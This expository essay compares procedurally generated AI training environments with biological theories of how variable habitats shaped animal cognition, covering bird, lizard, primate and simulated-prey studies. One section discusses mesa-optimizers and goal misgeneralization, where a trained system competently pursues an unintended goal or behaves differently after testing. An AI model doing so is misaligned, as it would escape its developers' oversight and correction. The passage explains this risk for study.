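# Procedurally generated and open-ended training environments as analogues of ecological variability

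## Changing habitats, varied training tasks and the idea that links them

Procedurally generated training environments are simulated worlds, levels or games that a program builds in far greater numbers than people could design by hand. AI researchers train agents in them because an agent that practises on a single fixed level often masters that level and little else. Some evolutionary biologists similarly hold that changing habitats, and food that is hard to find or get at, selected for flexible minds in animals. If the two processes are alike, the biology offers some guidance about how varied training affects artificial agents. Experiments on those agents would also offer some guidance about evolution, because researchers cannot rerun evolution under a steadier climate to see what changes.

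### Three hypotheses about animal minds

In *Environmental Hypotheses of Hominin Evolution* (1998), Richard Potts, a palaeoanthropologist at the Smithsonian Institution, proposed that environmental instability itself led to selection for versatility, an idea he calls variability selection. Most earlier accounts of human evolution explained upright walking, toolmaking and large brains as adaptations to one habitat, usually dry African savanna. Potts argued that landscapes, vegetation, animal communities and water sources changed so drastically over hundreds of thousands of years that a lineage faced one set of conditions after another, and traits suited to a single habitat eventually lost out to traits that had worked in new surroundings. The hypothesis does not require natural selection to anticipate change, because the versatility evolved through past upheavals and happens to help in later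 ones. In *Climate and human evolution* (2016), an interview with Climate.gov, Potts adds that the capacity to adjust evolves in a population, not in an individual. He thinks it could not evolve in a habitat that stayed stable or changed steadily in one direction.

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which biologists apply to animals in general, large brains evolved because flexible behaviour protects animals against environmental change. An animal that can find a new way to feed when its usual food runs out is more likely to survive, and a longer breeding life helps make up for the resources used to grow the brain. Cauchoix and Chaine (2016), in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, describe the hypothesis as an attempt to reconcile ecological and social explanations of intelligence, since novel conditions can come from the habitat or from other animals. *An intraspecific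 appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* singles out two ecological pressures, the food supply and the seasons. Where food is hard to predict, selection may favour better learning and memory. The buffering happens within an animal's lifetime, whereas Potts's process is too slow for any individual to notice.

The foraging hypotheses put the difficulty in the food. Rosati, in *Foraging Cognition* (2017), groups them under the name "ecological intelligence hypothesis" and lists the features of diet that supporters point to: complicated distribution in space and time, the need to extract some foods, and a fluctuating environment. Katharine Milton's version, from 1981, is about mental maps. As Zuberbühler and Janmaat explain in *Foraging Cognition in Nonhuman Primates* (2010), she traced large primate brains to the work of keeping track of fruit, which grows in scattered patches while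 leaves grow nearly everywhere. Parker and Gibson's version, from 1977, is about tools. Huber and O'Hara's encyclopedia entry, *Extractive Foraging Hypothesis, The* (2016), gives the claim as follows: intelligent tool use arose as a way to reach rich seasonal foods that sit inside a shell or some other casing, and the larger brains of great apes and early humans arose as part of the same adaptation. A forest could stay unchanged for a million years and still pose both problems. (The main rival to all of this is the social intelligence hypothesis, on which group life did most of the work. Rosati treats the two as complementary.)

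### Training agents in generated worlds

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and reward. At each step the agent, usually a neural network, receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and picks an action. From time to time the environment also returns a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The algorithm usually uses gradient descent, which calculates, for all the weights at once, which small changes would have improved the result, and makes them. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one play of a level, and training can take millions of episodes.

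Procedural generation supplies the training episodes. A designer writes a program that turns a random seed, which is a number, into a level. Different seeds give different mazes, for example, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited, as it is in Procgen and XLand, two well-known collections of generated games. The designer also chooses the task distribution, which is the set of tasks the agent may meet and the probability of meeting each. A huge number of levels can still have little variety, because a maze generator makes only mazes and anything its designer held constant is the same for every seed.

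Open-ended environments keep producing new, learnable challenges instead of drawing on a fixed set. The challenges must be learnable as well as new, because a screen of random static is always new but contains nothing to learn. One way to build such an environment is to put several learning agents in the same world, so that each agent's progress changes the problem for the others.

This effort rests on the view that an intelligence is only as general as its environment requires. Researchers are approaching a consensus on this, according to Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (2020). Oudeyer goes further in Eppe and Oudeyer's interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021). He denies that even human intelligence is general, and he sees no single scale on which to rank ants, dogs and people, because each species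 evolved to solve the problems of its own niche. If this is right, the design of the training environment determines much of what an agent can become.

### The mapping from evolution to training

Nisioti and Moulin-Frier based their comparison on meta-reinforcement learning, in which a network trains across many tasks and keeps its memory between attempts, so that it learns how to learn a new task. This training has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent adapts to a single environment, which they liken to the learning an animal does as it develops. The outer loop adjusts the inner one until it works well across a distribution of environments, which they liken to evolution. By extension, an episode corresponds to a lifetime and the task distribution to the range of habitats that a lineage passes through, though their paper does not spell this out.

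| Evolution | Training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection over generations | Outer loop: changes to the weights over many episodes |
| Inherited genes | The weights at the start of an episode |
| One lifetime | One episode, after which the agent's memory is wiped |
| Learning within a lifetime | Inner loop: changes in memory during the episode |
| The habitats a lineage meets | The task distribution |
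| Survival and offspring | Reward |

(In some versions of meta-reinforcement learning the inner loop changes weights as well. The table describes the versions that rely on memory.)

An agent without memory has only the outer loop. Its weights change during training, but within any single episode it resembles an animal that lives entirely by instinct. In this mapping, its training corresponds to evolution, even though people say that such an agent "learned" the game.

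The mapping also predicts when adaptability should help. In Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's summary of the ecological theory, selection may favour innate behaviour in a constant environment and plasticity in a varying one. Plasticity is the capacity of one genotype (or one trained network) to behave differently in different conditions, and the instructions for switching can themselves be innate. On this account, learning helps when conditions differ noticeably between generations but change slowly enough within one that past experience remains a guide. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier therefore advise AI researchers to set the rate of change carefully, so that environments vary fast enough across generations to make adaptability useful but stay similar enough for innate behaviour to remain useful too. A generator that draws a new level for each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends fits that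 description fairly well.

The comparison is loose, though, in some ways that matter. Natural selection needs a population in which variants arise by chance, some leave more offspring than others, and specialists can die out altogether, an essential step in Potts's account. Gradient descent works on one network and computes how to improve it rather than relying on chance variants. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier acknowledge that meta-reinforcement learning concentrates on a single learner, and they suggest studying speciation and extinction in groups of agents. Some researchers already run an evolutionary algorithm in the outer loop, so this mismatch reflects common practice and could change. The order of events also differs. A lineage lives through a wet era and then a dry one, whereas a training run usually mixes its levels, so each weight update averages over many of them and there is no long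 dry spell in which wet-weather skills could decay.

Brain tissue needs a continuous and reliable supply of nutrients, and Zuberbühler and Janmaat infer that a population may be able to enlarge its brains only if it eats better or saves energy elsewhere. A variable habitat could therefore favor either larger or smaller brains. *Geographic Variation in Organ Size in a Toad* contrasts the cognitive buffer hypothesis with an "expensive brain" hypothesis, on which energy shortages in fluctuating habitats lead to smaller brains. An artificial neural network doesn't normally face this constraint, because its designer chooses its size in advance, people supply its electricity, and its reward does not usually depend on how much computation an action took. The energy needed for a better strategy may explain why an animal follows a crude rule, but it probably doesn't explain why a network does.

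### What varies, and whether the agent can see it

Saying that an environment varied is a weak explanation by itself. In *Adapting to Environmental Heterogeneity* (2021), Desmond observes that every natural habitat varies, and that even the label "mountainous" is shorthand for a pattern of fluctuating altitude, vegetation, competitors and prey. Biologists have explained sex, multicellular bodies, cooperation and general intelligence as adaptations to variable or unpredictable surroundings, and an explanation this broad needs more detail before it can account for any one of them. Desmond contrasts the broad claims about cognition with the stricter position of the biologist Massimo Pigliucci, who holds that plasticity suits only certain patterns of variation in space and time.

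One such pattern is change between lifetimes rather than within one. Potts uses this difference to separate variability selection from what he calls the seasonality hypothesis. Winters and rainy seasons recur in every generation, so a lineage can adapt to them much as it would to any other regular feature of its environment. Potts believes that the long-term swings were also larger in total, but size is not a reliable way to tell the two apart. He himself quotes the climatologists Crowley and North, who point out that North American temperatures change far more from winter to summer than the yearly average changed between ice ages and warm periods. Variability selection requires different generations of one lineage to face conditions that reward different traits. In training, variation between lifetimes means a new level for each episode, while variation within a lifetime means that the layout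 or rules change during an episode.

Variation also differs in whether the agent can see it or must discover it. If the observation reveals which condition holds, one fixed set of instructions can cover every case, such as taking one action when the ground is white and another when it is green. Such an agent is plastic, but it never has to learn anything. If two conditions look identical but call for different actions, the agent has to try something, notice the result and remember it.

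Some variation makes no difference to the agent. Potts concedes that a species may follow its favoured habitat when a changing climate moves that habitat, and so continue to face the same problems. Similarly, a generator that only repaints the walls of a level gives the agent much the same problems to solve.

A foraging monkey meets most of these cases in an ordinary week. According to Zuberbühler and Janmaat, a group of large monkeys may range over as many as 100,000 trees, of which perhaps 50 to 4,000 carry ripe fruit at any one time. When fruit is in a tall, unobstructed crown, the monkey can see the variation, and heading for the fruit is a good rule wherever the monkey was born. But two fig trees with empty crowns look alike even if the monkeys recently stripped one and the other has not fruited yet. A monkey can tell them apart only by remembering earlier visits. The mangabeys that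 Janmaat and her colleagues followed were less likely to enter the stripped tree. Tree positions differ between home ranges but stay the same for years, so they are worth learning once. Which trees have fruit changes much faster, so a monkey has to keep revising what it knows.

A maze game can separate the same cases more clearly. In the first version, a generator builds a new maze for each episode and the agent sees the whole maze from above. The variation lies between lifetimes and is fully visible, so an agent with no memory could in principle find the route from the current view. The second version adds three identical doors, only one of which opens, and the generator picks that door afresh for each episode. The agent must now try the doors and remember which ones failed. In the third version, the working door changes halfway through the episode. The agent's memory then misleads it, and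 it does well only if it treats a failure as a reason to start exploring again. A report that an agent "trained on a million procedurally generated mazes" could describe any of these games.

### Competence, learning and planning

Accounts of what variety produces often run together broad competence, learning within a lifetime, and planning.

Broad competence means doing well on many tasks the agent has not met before. Researchers measure it by scoring the agent on unseen levels, but the score doesn't show how the agent succeeds. Learning within a lifetime means getting better at a new task through experience of it. A trained network with fixed weights can improve this way only through memory. Researchers call this in-context adaptation and can check for it by comparing the agent's later attempts with its first. Planning means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the outcomes of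 possible action sequences.

Stored rules, learning and planning can each occur without the others. An agent that has trained on enough mazes may have many rules such as "at a junction, take the branch that points towards the exit", and get through most new mazes without learning or planning. An agent can also learn without planning, by repeating whatever was rewarded last time. A conventional chess program plans without learning from the game it is playing, and it can only play chess.

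Planning is the hardest of these to establish from behaviour alone, because a good rule and a good plan often produce the same route. Animal researchers have the same problem. Rosati notes that many different mental processes could produce any given behaviour, so researchers can only infer the process, and they need controlled experiments to do so. Failures are also hard to interpret. When wild capuchins went to a near feeding site although a far one held up to twelve times as much food, Zuberbühler and Janmaat could not tell whether the monkeys lacked a mental picture of the far site or had weighed up the distance and the competition. With a neural network, researchers can at least examine the internal workings directly.

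A heuristic is a fixed rule that maps cues to actions without comparing the consequences of alternatives. A world model is an internal representation that predicts how the environment responds to actions. An agent can have a world model and still not plan. For example, it may anticipate that a door will close behind it but walk through out of habit. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for actions that score well on an internal objective. The prefix "mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta", because the model is a second optimizer produced by the first, the training process. Its internal objective need not match the reward that shaped it. The standard illustration is evolution, which favoured apes that left many descendants but produced animals that seek fruit rather than descendants.

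AI safety researchers care whether training has produced heuristics or a mesa-optimizer because the two tend to fail in different ways. A heuristic whose cue disappears usually produces useless behaviour, which testers notice. A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective can still pursue it capably in new surroundings. This is one route to goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Another is a simple rule that coincided with the intended goal in training, which can look just as purposeful afterwards. A planner can also put together sequences of actions that never occurred in training, so its past behaviour is a limited guide to what it will do next.

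Learning within a lifetime creates a different problem, because after a hundred attempts at a new task an agent may not behave as it did when testers examined it before release, even though its weights have not changed.

Some theorists argue that more varied training tasks make mesa-optimizers (learned models that are themselves optimizers) more likely, because no set of fixed rules could cover all the tasks. If they are right, developers who add variety to make their agents more reliable may also make them more likely to competently pursue the wrong goal.

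## Animals in variable habitats and hard foraging niches

If changing habitats and hard-to-get food made minds more flexible, living species should still show the effect. Biologists look for it by comparing many species, using statistics that account for shared ancestry because close relatives resemble each other anyway. Large-brained birds seem to cope better with variable habitats, but they don't seem to have evolved their large brains there. Behavioural tests have given more mixed results, and in one family of lizards the species from more seasonal places did worse.

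### Birds: which came first?

In most of the evidence on birds, brain size stands in for cognition. In *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017) split the cognitive buffer hypothesis into two claims and tested each using relative brain size, which is how far a species' brain exceeds the size predicted from its body.

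The first claim is that a large brain helps a species get through changeable conditions. Fristoe and his co-authors used counts of North American birds, made by volunteers along fixed routes every year since 1966, to estimate how much the populations of 126 species vary from year to year. Small-brained species had less stable populations where the climate was more variable, while large-brained species had about equally stable populations in variable and stable climates. The analysis controlled for lifespan, number of young, body size, migration and other variables. The full model explained only 22% of the differences in stability, so other influences matter a good deal, but the buffering effect looks real.

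The evidence did not support the second claim, that variable habitats caused the large brains. The team took 1,288 non-migratory bird species from around the world and estimated how often lineages had switched between small and large brains, and between stable and variable habitats. If variability drives brain growth, the switch from small to large should happen more often in variable habitats, but it did not. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Which came first*, Botero explains that large brains were equally likely to evolve in either kind of habitat, and that birds which already had them were more likely to colonise the variable ones.

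Both histories would leave the same correlation behind. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* reports such a correlation, and concedes that its method cannot settle the order of events. Some evidence that colonisation really works this way comes from *Smart Moves*, on amphibians and reptiles that people had moved to new regions. Larger-brained species established themselves more often in six of seven parts of the world. (The exception was Australasia, where small-brained species did better, possibly because food there is too scarce to support an expensive organ.)

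The reconstruction is limited because it describes each species' habitat by its present range and sorts brains and climates into two classes each, though the team tried several cut-offs. Botero also wonders whether climate is the right thing to measure. Many parrots evolved large brains in wet tropical forests with very steady weather, but these forests may still be quite variable for them. Many of these parrots eat seeds and fruits that contain toxins, so they have to vary their diet and keep track of which foods are available where and when.

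Whether birds became flexible before or after moving into variable habitats matters a lot for the comparison with AI training. If Fristoe and colleagues are right, most were already flexible when they arrived. The AI counterpart would be an agent that became capable elsewhere and then did well in a varied environment. Its success there would be poor evidence that variety makes agents capable.

### Lizards from seasonal places

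Brain size is a crude proxy for cognitive ability, so direct tests of behaviour are more informative. De Meester, Van Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with lacertids*, gave five tests to 13 species of lacertid lizards, with 8 to 71 animals per species. Lacertids suit the question because they don't form complex social groups, which largely rules out social complexity, the main rival explanation. The team calculated how much temperature, rainfall and vegetation greenness varied within a year in each species' home area.

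| Test | What the lizard had to do | Success | Link with seasonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibitory control | Reach over the wall of a clear dish instead of striking at the prey through it | 76% of animals | Worse where vegetation was more seasonal: −0.24 (−0.45 to −0.04) |
| Lid removal | Push or lift a disc off the dish | 22% of trials | Weak trend, same direction: −0.18 (−0.43 to 0.03) |
| Escape box | Slide a door open to reach a warm hiding place | 46% of trials | None found |
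| Spatial learning | Learn which of two identical shelters is safe | 42% of animals | None found |
| Reversal learning | Relearn after the two shelters swap roles | 43% of animals | Weak trend, worse where rainfall was more seasonal: −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.00) |
| Spatial and reversal learning together | Succeed in both phases | 11% of animals | Worse where rainfall was more seasonal: −7.84 (−18.03 to 0.66) |

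(The numbers in the last column are model coefficients for success, with 95% intervals. Their sizes are not comparable from row to row.)

Every link found was evidence against the idea that variability produces flexibility, but the evidence is weak. De Meester and colleagues required an interval to exclude zero, and the result for success in both phases, which bears most directly on flexible learning, does not meet that standard. They also tested 12 measures of performance against three kinds of seasonality. Of these 36 comparisons, one or two should look significant by chance, and only three did, two of them from the same test. One species may also account for much of the pattern. *Eremias brenchleyi* comes from a place that is highly seasonal on all three measures, and only 17% of its members passed the inhibitory control test and 3% the reversal test. The safest reading is that the results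 from these lizards don't support the cognitive buffer hypothesis, and are perhaps slight evidence against it.

Ashton and Baeckens (2023), in *Digest*, a commentary on the lizard study, conclude that "stochastic" environments can hamper the evolution of cognition. But that study measured variation within the year, so it bears on seasonality and doesn't test Potts's variability selection.

De Meester and colleagues offer several explanations. Most lacertids are inactive in cold winters and at the hottest times of summer, so they don't have to deal with much of the variation. Food shortages may make a brain that uses a lot of energy a disadvantage. A habitat could also change too fast for animals to benefit from learning about it.

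The evidence from other animals is mixed. In studies that De Meester and colleagues review, chimpanzees, black-capped chickadees and woodpecker finches show better tool use, problem-solving or reversal learning in more seasonal places. Great tits and mountain chickadees show the opposite pattern. Among reptiles, sleepy lizards from dry, unpredictable habitats are more flexible than a related skink from milder ones, while Aegean wall lizards from a more seasonal island are worse at reversal learning than mainland ones. Warm-bloodedness doesn't explain the difference, since both results occur in warm-blooded animals and in reptiles.

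### Difficult diets and self-control

The behavioural evidence for the foraging hypotheses looks better at first. In Rosati's case for ecological intelligence, as *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (2025) summarises it, an animal needs self-control to suppress old habits so that it can leave a patch that is no longer productive, take up a new food, or find a new way of getting at one.

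*The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014), the largest test of this kind so far, compared 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds on two tasks. In the "A not B" task, an animal found food in container A three times in a row, then watched an experimenter put food in A and move it to container B. Searching A again counted as a failure. In the cylinder task, the animal first learned to fetch food from the open side of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal had to keep going round to the side even though it could now see the food straight ahead. Scores on the two tasks were moderately correlated across species (0.53).

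Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of self-control across all the species. MacLean and colleagues examined diet only in primates. Dietary breadth, the number of food categories that field observers have seen a species eat, strongly predicted self-control. Dietary breadth and brain volume together accounted for 80% of the differences between species, and breadth had the larger independent effect (an r² of 0.59, against 0.28 for brain volume). Group size did not predict self-control, whether the team counted the whole group or only the animals that forage together. This was surprising because researchers have often credited social life with the growth of primate brains.

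The share of fruit in a species' diet, the size of its home range and the distance it travels in a day didn't predict self-control either. This fits poorly with Milton's argument that tracking scattered fruit drove primate intelligence, but doesn't refute it, because neither task tests memory for places. MacLean and colleagues suggest that such pressures may shape more specialised abilities, which would need separate tests.

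Even the strong result has several possible explanations. A varied diet may have selected for self-control, animals that already had self-control may have been able to exploit more foods, or a broad diet may have supplied the energy for a larger brain. The second possibility raises the same question of causal order as the bird studies. MacLean and colleagues think diet probably acted both as a selection pressure and as a source of energy, because dietary breadth still predicted performance after they controlled for brain volume. The sample is also smaller than the headline suggests, since the degrees of freedom in the combined model imply about 14 primate species.

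Later work has made the result look narrower:

- *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) returns to the same data and finds that only monkeys and apes beat chance on the "A not B" task. The other groups contain so few species, three in the case of birds, that this could be a shortage of data.
- In common pheasants, the birds that did badly on detour and cylinder tasks had wider diets, as *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* notes. That is the opposite of the primate pattern, though it compares individuals within one species.
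- *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* used a different kind of test, in which a bird must turn down a small reward now to get a better one later. African grey parrots, which eat many things, beat two specialised macaws but also a macaw that is a generalist like themselves. Feeding habits can't explain all of that.

The parrot test also raises doubts about what MacLean's tasks measured. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* distinguishes true self-control, the ability to refuse a small reward for a later and larger one, from motor self-regulation, which only requires the animal to stop an unproductive movement. The cylinder task tests motor self-regulation. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of the data set but argues that it gives no insight into how self-control evolved. Stopping an unproductive movement is still useful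 to a flexible animal, but it is far less demanding than planning, and an animal could do it with a well-tuned habit.

### Sturdy instead of smart

In some variable habitats, the cost of brain tissue seems to have led birds to two opposite solutions.

Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, examined 1,280 bird species that stay in one region all year. In most of the world, their relative brain sizes form an ordinary bell curve. Where winters are harsh and temperatures swing unpredictably, very large and very small brains are both unusually common, and few species fall in between. The small-brained residents, such as grouse, tend to have large bodies and many young. They can live on twigs, buds and conifer needles, which remain plentiful under snow but require a large gut that uses a lot of energy. In the Washington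 University account, Botero describes ptarmigans, a kind of grouse, as having perhaps evolved to be "sturdy rather than smart." Migratory birds that breed in the same regions show no such split, which suggests that winter is responsible.

The traits that variability favours therefore seem to depend on how else a lineage can cope with it. Averaging over both groups would hide this, which may be one reason comparative studies disagree so much.

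### When ignoring information wins

Even an animal that can afford good senses may do better without them, because cues are noisy and acting on a wrong one can be fatal. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (2024), built a mathematical model of this choice. Their running example is a jellyfish that may or may not have a predator nearby. An "information ignorer" has no touch receptors and always swims briskly. It is as safe as it can be, but wastes energy whenever there is no predator. An information user has receptors and flees only when the signal passes a threshold. It saves energy, but it sometimes misses a predator, and it pays for its receptors all the time. (Sense organs can be expensive: a blowfly's retina takes 8% of its energy.)

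Turner and colleagues define the complexity of an environment, γ, by comparing the costs of the two possible errors:

$$\gamma = \frac{(v_c - v_f)(1-p)}{(v_h - v_m)\,p}$$

Here p is the probability that a predator is present. The numerator is the loss from a needless escape (the payoff for correctly staying, $v_c$, minus the payoff for a false alarm, $v_f$), multiplied by the probability that no predator is present. The denominator is the loss from missing a predator (the payoff for correctly fleeing, $v_h$, minus the payoff for failing to flee, $v_m$), multiplied by p. The model assumes that always fleeing is the best fixed strategy, so γ lies between 0 and 1. The environment counts as complex when γ is near 1 and both errors matter about equally, and as regular when γ is near 0 and missing a predator matters far more than fleeing needlessly.

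This differs from complexity in the everyday sense, because a habitat could change hourly and still score close to 0 if the same response were nearly always the safe one.

An information user can spread through a population of ignorers when

$$\gamma\,P(\text{stay} \mid \text{no predator}) - P(\text{stay} \mid \text{predator}) > \kappa y$$

where y is how well the receptors separate the two situations, in standard deviations of the cue, and κ is the cost of the receptors per unit of y, divided by the bottom line of γ.

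In one of the paper's illustrations, a predator is present a quarter of the time. An animal loses 40 units if it misses a predator and about 6.7 if it escapes needlessly, so γ is 0.5. Suppose a mutant has receptors with a y of 1.5, which use up 1.5 units. If it is jumpy, with a threshold half a standard deviation below the neutral point, it rests on about 60% of safe occasions and misses about 11% of predators. It gains 3.0 units and loses 1.1, which leaves it ahead of the ignorer after subtracting the 1.5 units for the receptors. With the threshold half a standard deviation above neutral, it rests on 89% of safe occasions but misses 40% of predators. Its net gain is then about 0.5, less than the receptors use, so the ignorer does better. The jumpy animal makes more mistakes overall (about 33% of the time, against 18%), but they are mostly needless escapes, which are less harmful than missed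 predators.

The main, more general result is that greater complexity lets information users invade with a wider range of receptors and thresholds. In a more regular environment, they can invade only if their bias guards against the more harmful error, and the right bias can make up for poor receptors. Later evolution depends on history. If predators become deadlier, making the environment more regular, a lineage with good receptors may improve them further while one with crude receptors loses them altogether.

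The model includes no learning, because its jellyfish inherits its threshold and keeps it for life. It therefore explains when responding to cues is beneficial at all, which requires much less than learning or planning. It does show why greater variability is a bad predictor unless we also consider drawbacks and errors.

### What a fair analogue in AI would need

Artificial agents usually incur no penalty for observing or computing, which corresponds to setting κ to zero in the Turner model. The inequality then implies that, however weak the cue, there is some threshold at which an agent that uses it outperforms one that ignores it. The grouse's strategy loses much of its advantage when brains carry no penalty. An experiment to test the biological hypothesis would have to penalize the agent for observing or computing, and let it put its limited resources into a robust alternative instead.

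It would also need real scarcity. Bad spells must reduce the agent's return, and the agent must not be able to wait them out as the lizards do. Otherwise, the agent never has to deal with the variation the designer added.

The variation must also contain something the agent can learn within its lifetime. The lizards that learned which shelter was safe needed about eight trials on average, and De Meester and colleagues waited 15 trials before swapping the shelters. If they had swapped them every four trials, or tested each animal only four times, even a good learner would have had little chance to benefit from what it learned. The equivalent for an artificial agent is the number of attempts it gets at a task before the episode ends.

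## Simulated prey: where planning beats habit

Studies of living species rarely show which feature of a habitat makes flexible behaviour worth having, because they can't hold the animal fixed while the habitat changes, as a simulation can. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, put the same simulated prey in about 200 small worlds, controlled it sometimes by planning and sometimes by habit, and counted how often it escaped a predator. Planning helped a lot in patchy terrain but made no detectable difference in open or densely packed terrain.

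Mugan and MacIver (2020) wanted to know why land animals seem to plan more than fish do. Vertebrates could see roughly 100 times farther once they left the water, which gave them more time to choose a response to a distant predator. But seeing farther was not enough without the right kind of terrain.

### The prey, the predator and the two controllers

The world is a grid of 15 by 15 cells. The prey always starts in the middle of the bottom edge and must reach a safe cell in the middle of the top edge, at least 14 moves away. It moves one cell at a time in one of four directions and cannot stand still. The predator starts in a random cell. It chases the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moves at random. It covers two cells on half of its turns, so on average it is 1.5 times as fast as the prey.

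The planning controller uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that estimates the value of a move by simulating many ways the game could continue. Before each move, the controller goes through these steps:

1. It takes the predator's position or, if the predator is out of sight, draws a likely position from a running estimate.
2. It simulates moves by both animals, starting from the current position.
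3. When it reaches a position it has not simulated before, it finishes the run with random moves until the prey is safe or caught, and uses the result to update the values of the moves that led there.
4. It repeats this up to 5,000 times, makes one real move (usually the one with the highest value), and starts again.

In positions where it has already tried every move, the search picks the move a with the highest score:

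$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here Q(s,a) is the average result of move a in position s, N(s) is the number of visits to that position, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move there. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried moves, scaled by c, which is set to 100. With four possible moves per step, 5,000 simulated states cover about six moves ahead, since 4⁶ is 4,096. That is less than half the distance to safety, and beyond it the planner relies only on the random play.

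To build the habit controller, Mugan and MacIver ran the planner at its full 5,000 states and saved every sequence of moves that ended in safety. The controller picks one of these sequences and carries it out to the end, whatever the predator does. If the predator is visible at the start, the controller chooses only among sequences that worked against a predator in that position.

The habit was deliberately built from the planner's own paths, because with separate training, a difference in survival might only have shown that one controller had more information than the other.

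### Open water and cluttered land

The first experiment used an empty grid to represent open water. The prey saw between one and five cells ahead, while the predator saw everything. Planning became more useful as the prey saw farther, but survival stayed at about 10% or below. Habit roughly matched the full planner at all five visual ranges, with no statistically significant differences (p from 0.20 to 0.74). The successful paths were similar and tended to follow the walls, so replaying an earlier one worked about as well as planning a new one.

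The second experiment added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight. The prey could otherwise see the whole grid. Mugan and MacIver measured clutter by entropy, which depends on the share p of cells that contain an obstacle:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An empty grid scores 0, and a half-filled one would score 1. The researchers generated 20 random layouts at each of ten scores from 0 to 0.9, and ran 50 trials for nearly every combination of layout, planning budget and one of five predator starting positions.

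| Terrain | Entropy | Average number of obstacles in 225 cells | Paths that led to safety | Planning compared with habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.0–0.3 | 0 to 13 | Much alike, often along the walls | No significant difference |
| Patchy | 0.4–0.6 | 20 to 35 | Varied, with hiding and diversions | Planning better (p < 0.0001) |
| Packed | 0.7–0.9 | 45 to 75 | One or two routes through the gaps | No significant difference |

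Survival also peaked in patchy terrain, though at no more than about 45%. Raising the planner's budget from 100 to 5,000 simulated states helped most there too. The peak came when obstacles filled only 9% to 16% of the cells.

Long sight still mattered. When Mugan and MacIver cut the prey's vision to five cells or fewer in the layouts with the most varied escape paths, the planner did about as badly as the habit controller had done with full sight, and the prey stopped hiding. The planner now chose moves based on an average over many possible predator positions, and those moves often got the prey killed.

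### Why planning peaks in the middle

MacIver explains in Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* that in open space "you just need to run in the opposite direction and hope for the best." Packed terrain offers few routes, and the prey can't see far enough to choose well. Patchy terrain offers several routes, and the best one depends on what the predator does.

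Suppose a block of obstacles stands between the prey and safety, with a gap on either side. The prey should head for the gap the predator doesn't choose. Prey following a stored path must commit to a side before the predator has moved, but prey that plans can wait for the predator to commit first. In the simulations, the planning prey did something similar, shuffling back and forth behind an obstacle, which was as close as it could get to hiding.

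Planning also seems to matter more in some parts of a layout than in others. Mugan and MacIver scored each cell by its eigenvector centrality, a measure of how well connected it is:

$$x_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j A_{ij}x_j$$

The table A has a 1 wherever the prey can step from cell i to cell j, and its largest eigenvalue, λ, sets the scale. A cell scores highly if its neighbours do, so the middle of a clearing scores high and a dead end scores low. Patchy layouts have clusters of high-scoring cells next to clusters of low-scoring ones. In these layouts, a hybrid controller that used habit in enclosed areas and planned only when entering or crossing open ones survived about as often as the full-time planner (p = 0.09 for the difference).

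Despite that result, the hybrid may survive slightly less often than full planning. *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments* (Mugan and MacIver, 2019), an earlier version of the work, reports that the hybrid used habit 75% to 85% of the time and had a survival rate 9% lower than full planning. That loss is still worth accepting if planning takes a lot of computation.

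### What the planner got for free

The prey had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chooses its moves. Mugan and MacIver defend this as a way to separate the effect of planning from that of learning a map. They concede that no animal could run their algorithm, and they expect animals to perform no better than it does.

The simulated prey lost 1 point per move, 25 for hitting a wall or obstacle and 100 for being caught, and gained 1,000 for reaching safety. It lost no points for simulating future states, and the predator waited while it planned. The simulations therefore measure the benefit of planning without subtracting the time and resources it would use. This hardly matters in open and packed terrain, where planning had no clear advantage even without a penalty for computation. In patchy terrain, a large enough penalty could cancel the benefit, just as the resources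 needed for brain tissue may have favoured sturdy grouse over clever ones.

*Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same laboratory, put a time limit on planning. Two thirsty mice crossed an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and fired puffs of air. The mice escaped the puff in 86% of 230 runs. At a mouse's speed, a planner has about 150 milliseconds per move, enough to sample roughly 1,000 branches. In a simulation that paused while it planned, the standard planner needed 175,000 branches per decision to do as well as the mice.

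A modified planner needed only about 100. It branched only at places where connectedness changes sharply, and considered only the shortest paths between them. In 100 runs each against the real robot, the modified planner performed comparably to the mice, but the standard one did not. So planning can be worthwhile under time pressure if the agent has a way to identify where to plan. The experiment doesn't test whether planning loses its value in open or packed terrain, because Espinosa and colleagues arranged the obstacles to make strategy as useful as possible.

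Another weakness of the open-water result is that at most 10% of prey survived, so two controllers couldn't differ by more than 10 percentage points. The predator was faster than the prey and could see the whole grid, so the experiment may partly show that nothing works against such a predator. Mugan and MacIver expect that a predator that couldn't see as far would raise survival without changing the main findings.

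### Habit was a weak rival

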